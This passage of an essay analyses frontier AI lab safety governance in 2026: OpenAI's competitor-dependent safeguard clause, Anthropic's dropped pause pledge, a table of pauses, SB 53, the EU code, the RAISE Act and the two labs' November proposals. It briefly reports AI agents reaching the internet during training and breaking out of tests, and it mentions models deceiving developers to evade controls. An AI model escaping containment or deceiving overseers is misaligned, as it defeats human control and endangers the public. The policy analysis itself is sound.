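Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In the following months it moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 others and had begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

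OpenAI seems to have widened its monitoring faster than Anthropic, which in October had not yet met its goal of monitoring all critical AI development inside the company. Anthropic probably did more to change who works on safety. Moving a researcher to safety work takes longer to produce results than switching on a monitor, but the researcher can look for problems that nobody has designed a monitor to catch.

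### Rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

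The argument for the clause is about marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. If a rival's model freely explains how to attack a type of industrial computer, OpenAI's refusal to explain it inconveniences legitimate engineers but barely slows a criminal, who can use the rival's model.

This reasoning works for some kinds of misuse but not for misalignment. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to break out of a test. But the clause covers any tracked capability area and doesn't distinguish between misuse and misalignment.

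The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also a weak limit. If the rival blocks 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 95%, OpenAI could drop to 50% and still meet it. A third company with a similar clause could then block only 45%. Everyone would be less safe, even though both companies would still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

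OpenAI has not publicly announced using the clause. Competitors can still affect its decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a public announcement when it does so.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards to manage. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that, under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

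Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the chance to study the most advanced models. Some of the security Anthropic expected to need was beyond what one company could achieve, and governments had been slow to act. Jared Kaplan, the co-founder who had served as Responsible Scaling Officer, told Time that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping alone.

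Critics replied that Anthropic had removed the promise just as it was becoming relevant. Chris Painter of METR told Time that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A duty to pause that depends on a significant lead will therefore seldom apply, which strengthens the criticism.

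The old pledge had also put pressure on other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. If this works as well as he believes, dropping a well-known promise should have the opposite effect. Anthropic was right that a pause by one company might achieve little, but its argument gave too little weight to the pledge's effect on other companies' standards.

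### Pausing without a pledge

Both companies paused work later that year anyway.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Work that stopped | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be Critical |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same |
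| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Followed the breaches it disclosed in July |
| OpenAI | 11 days from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

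The 11-day figure comes from IT Home, a Chinese technology news site that summarized OpenAI's November announcement. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

Anthropic's delay is the most interesting case because no emergency forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and stronger security for its model weights before training the next generation. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic intends to wait longer if the improvements are still inadequate in January.

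Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the delay did not affect what it was selling at the time. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

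The same post contains the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in its October share prospectus that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month. Because a false statement there could expose the company to legal action, securities law gives the public more reason to believe in the pause than anything in Anthropic's safety policy does.

A company can pause without having promised to, but a pledge gives staff and outsiders a standard to cite when managers don't want to stop. Without a pledge, the public hears about the pauses a company chose to make but can't tell when else it should have paused.

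### What the laws require inside a company

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, handles risks from internal use and makes sure its staff apply the rules.

If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These duties make it harder for a company to weaken its commitments unnoticed, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

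The European Union's code of practice goes into more detail about internal organisation. Besides having someone check their risk management, companies that sign it must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, and supporting and challenging the managers. They must also give the people with these duties enough staff, money and authority. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

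New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, with published frameworks and a new state office to oversee them. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only when an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The Hugging Face attack may not count as an incident under SB 53. Most of the law's definitions require death, injury or a catastrophic harm, and no one has reported that the attack caused any of these. Another definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes tests designed to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether an evaluation of hacking skill is such a test.

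Under the European code, signatories should report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, a provision that fits the attack better. But the code may not cover a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

California relied on older and broader law when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Inc. Russia, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of unfair competition and of creating a continuing threat to public safety. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its testing. The complaint describes at least 80 incidents. ITPro quotes Bonta's claim that the company "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

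OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. It says every large developer faces such risks and that the lawsuit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. Anthropic's incidents support OpenAI's claim that the risks are widespread, but a fault can be serious even if other companies share it. If the state wins, a court could order changes to testing that no safety framework required.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

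OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for the Californian and European rules, covers how the company finds and reports incidents, who is responsible for managing risk, and how it approves changes to the framework. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic had similarly separated its compliance framework for SB 53 from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025.

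A company has practical reasons to keep its own safety rules in a separate document from the one it writes for regulators. Regulators want particular information in a particular order, and the company may want to try a new safeguard before it becomes a legal obligation. If the safeguard fails, the company can then drop it without a legal argument over the wording.

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep that framework vague. OpenAI's rule to halt development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, while in the document it published under SB 53, OpenAI commits to safety measures suited to a model's capability. A regulator would find it far easier to prove a breach of the rule to halt development.

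A company that broke its voluntary framework might still violate SB 53, which forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that critics will base legal accusations on detailed promises. OpenAI's lawyers have almost certainly noticed that more precise wording makes such accusations easier.

There is less evidence that the law has made companies abandon promises altogether. Anthropic removed its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but competition, the reason it gave, explains the removal better than the law does. Anthropic had already separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy, so it had little need to delete the pledge to avoid enforcement.

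For now, SB 53 probably does more good than harm. It requires the largest developers to have a framework, which some companies in the AI Safety Index lacked. It sets a minimum for publishing rules and reporting incidents, but lets each company decide how much danger should trigger a safeguard. To stop companies from loosening that threshold, a legislature would have to set part of it itself.

### The limits that Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in November 2026

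On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal for limits that would apply across the industry. Amodei wants legislation for companies at or near the frontier. According to Mynavi News, it would have five parts:

- Companies would assess risks when they start training or internally using a new frontier model, as well as before release, and would publish serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could block an unacceptably dangerous one.
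- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Models above set levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. It would give researchers time to study each model before it influenced the next. Amodei would treat federal law as a minimum in most areas and let states go further. Companies would remain liable for damage they caused through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules.

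Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on its own, with an exception for safety and security research. If major releases come roughly 110 days apart, as Gomez and colleagues estimate, 14 days is about an eighth of the gap, and the 60 to 90 days Anthropic is asking for as a rule is about half to four-fifths of it. The proposed wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is prepared to adopt alone, which gives some idea of how much competition limits what a lab will do by itself.

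In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They call for continued work on smarter AI and offer their ideas as a starting point for shared safety standards. The limit is in one way more ambitious than a waiting period, because it implies that some systems should not exist until people can keep up. It is also much harder to write into law, because inspectors would need an agreed way to compare a model's abilities with those of a whole society, while for a 60-day waiting period they only need to count the days.

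Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that safety experts think Amodei's slowdown plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build superintelligent AI first. That objection is weaker against an international agreement than against a ban in one country, but no such agreement exists.

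Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have supported legislation on AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, warns that the White House may resist, since President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. A bill would also take time. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If Congress took a year to pass his proposals, a company that releases a major model every 110 days would release about three more in that time.
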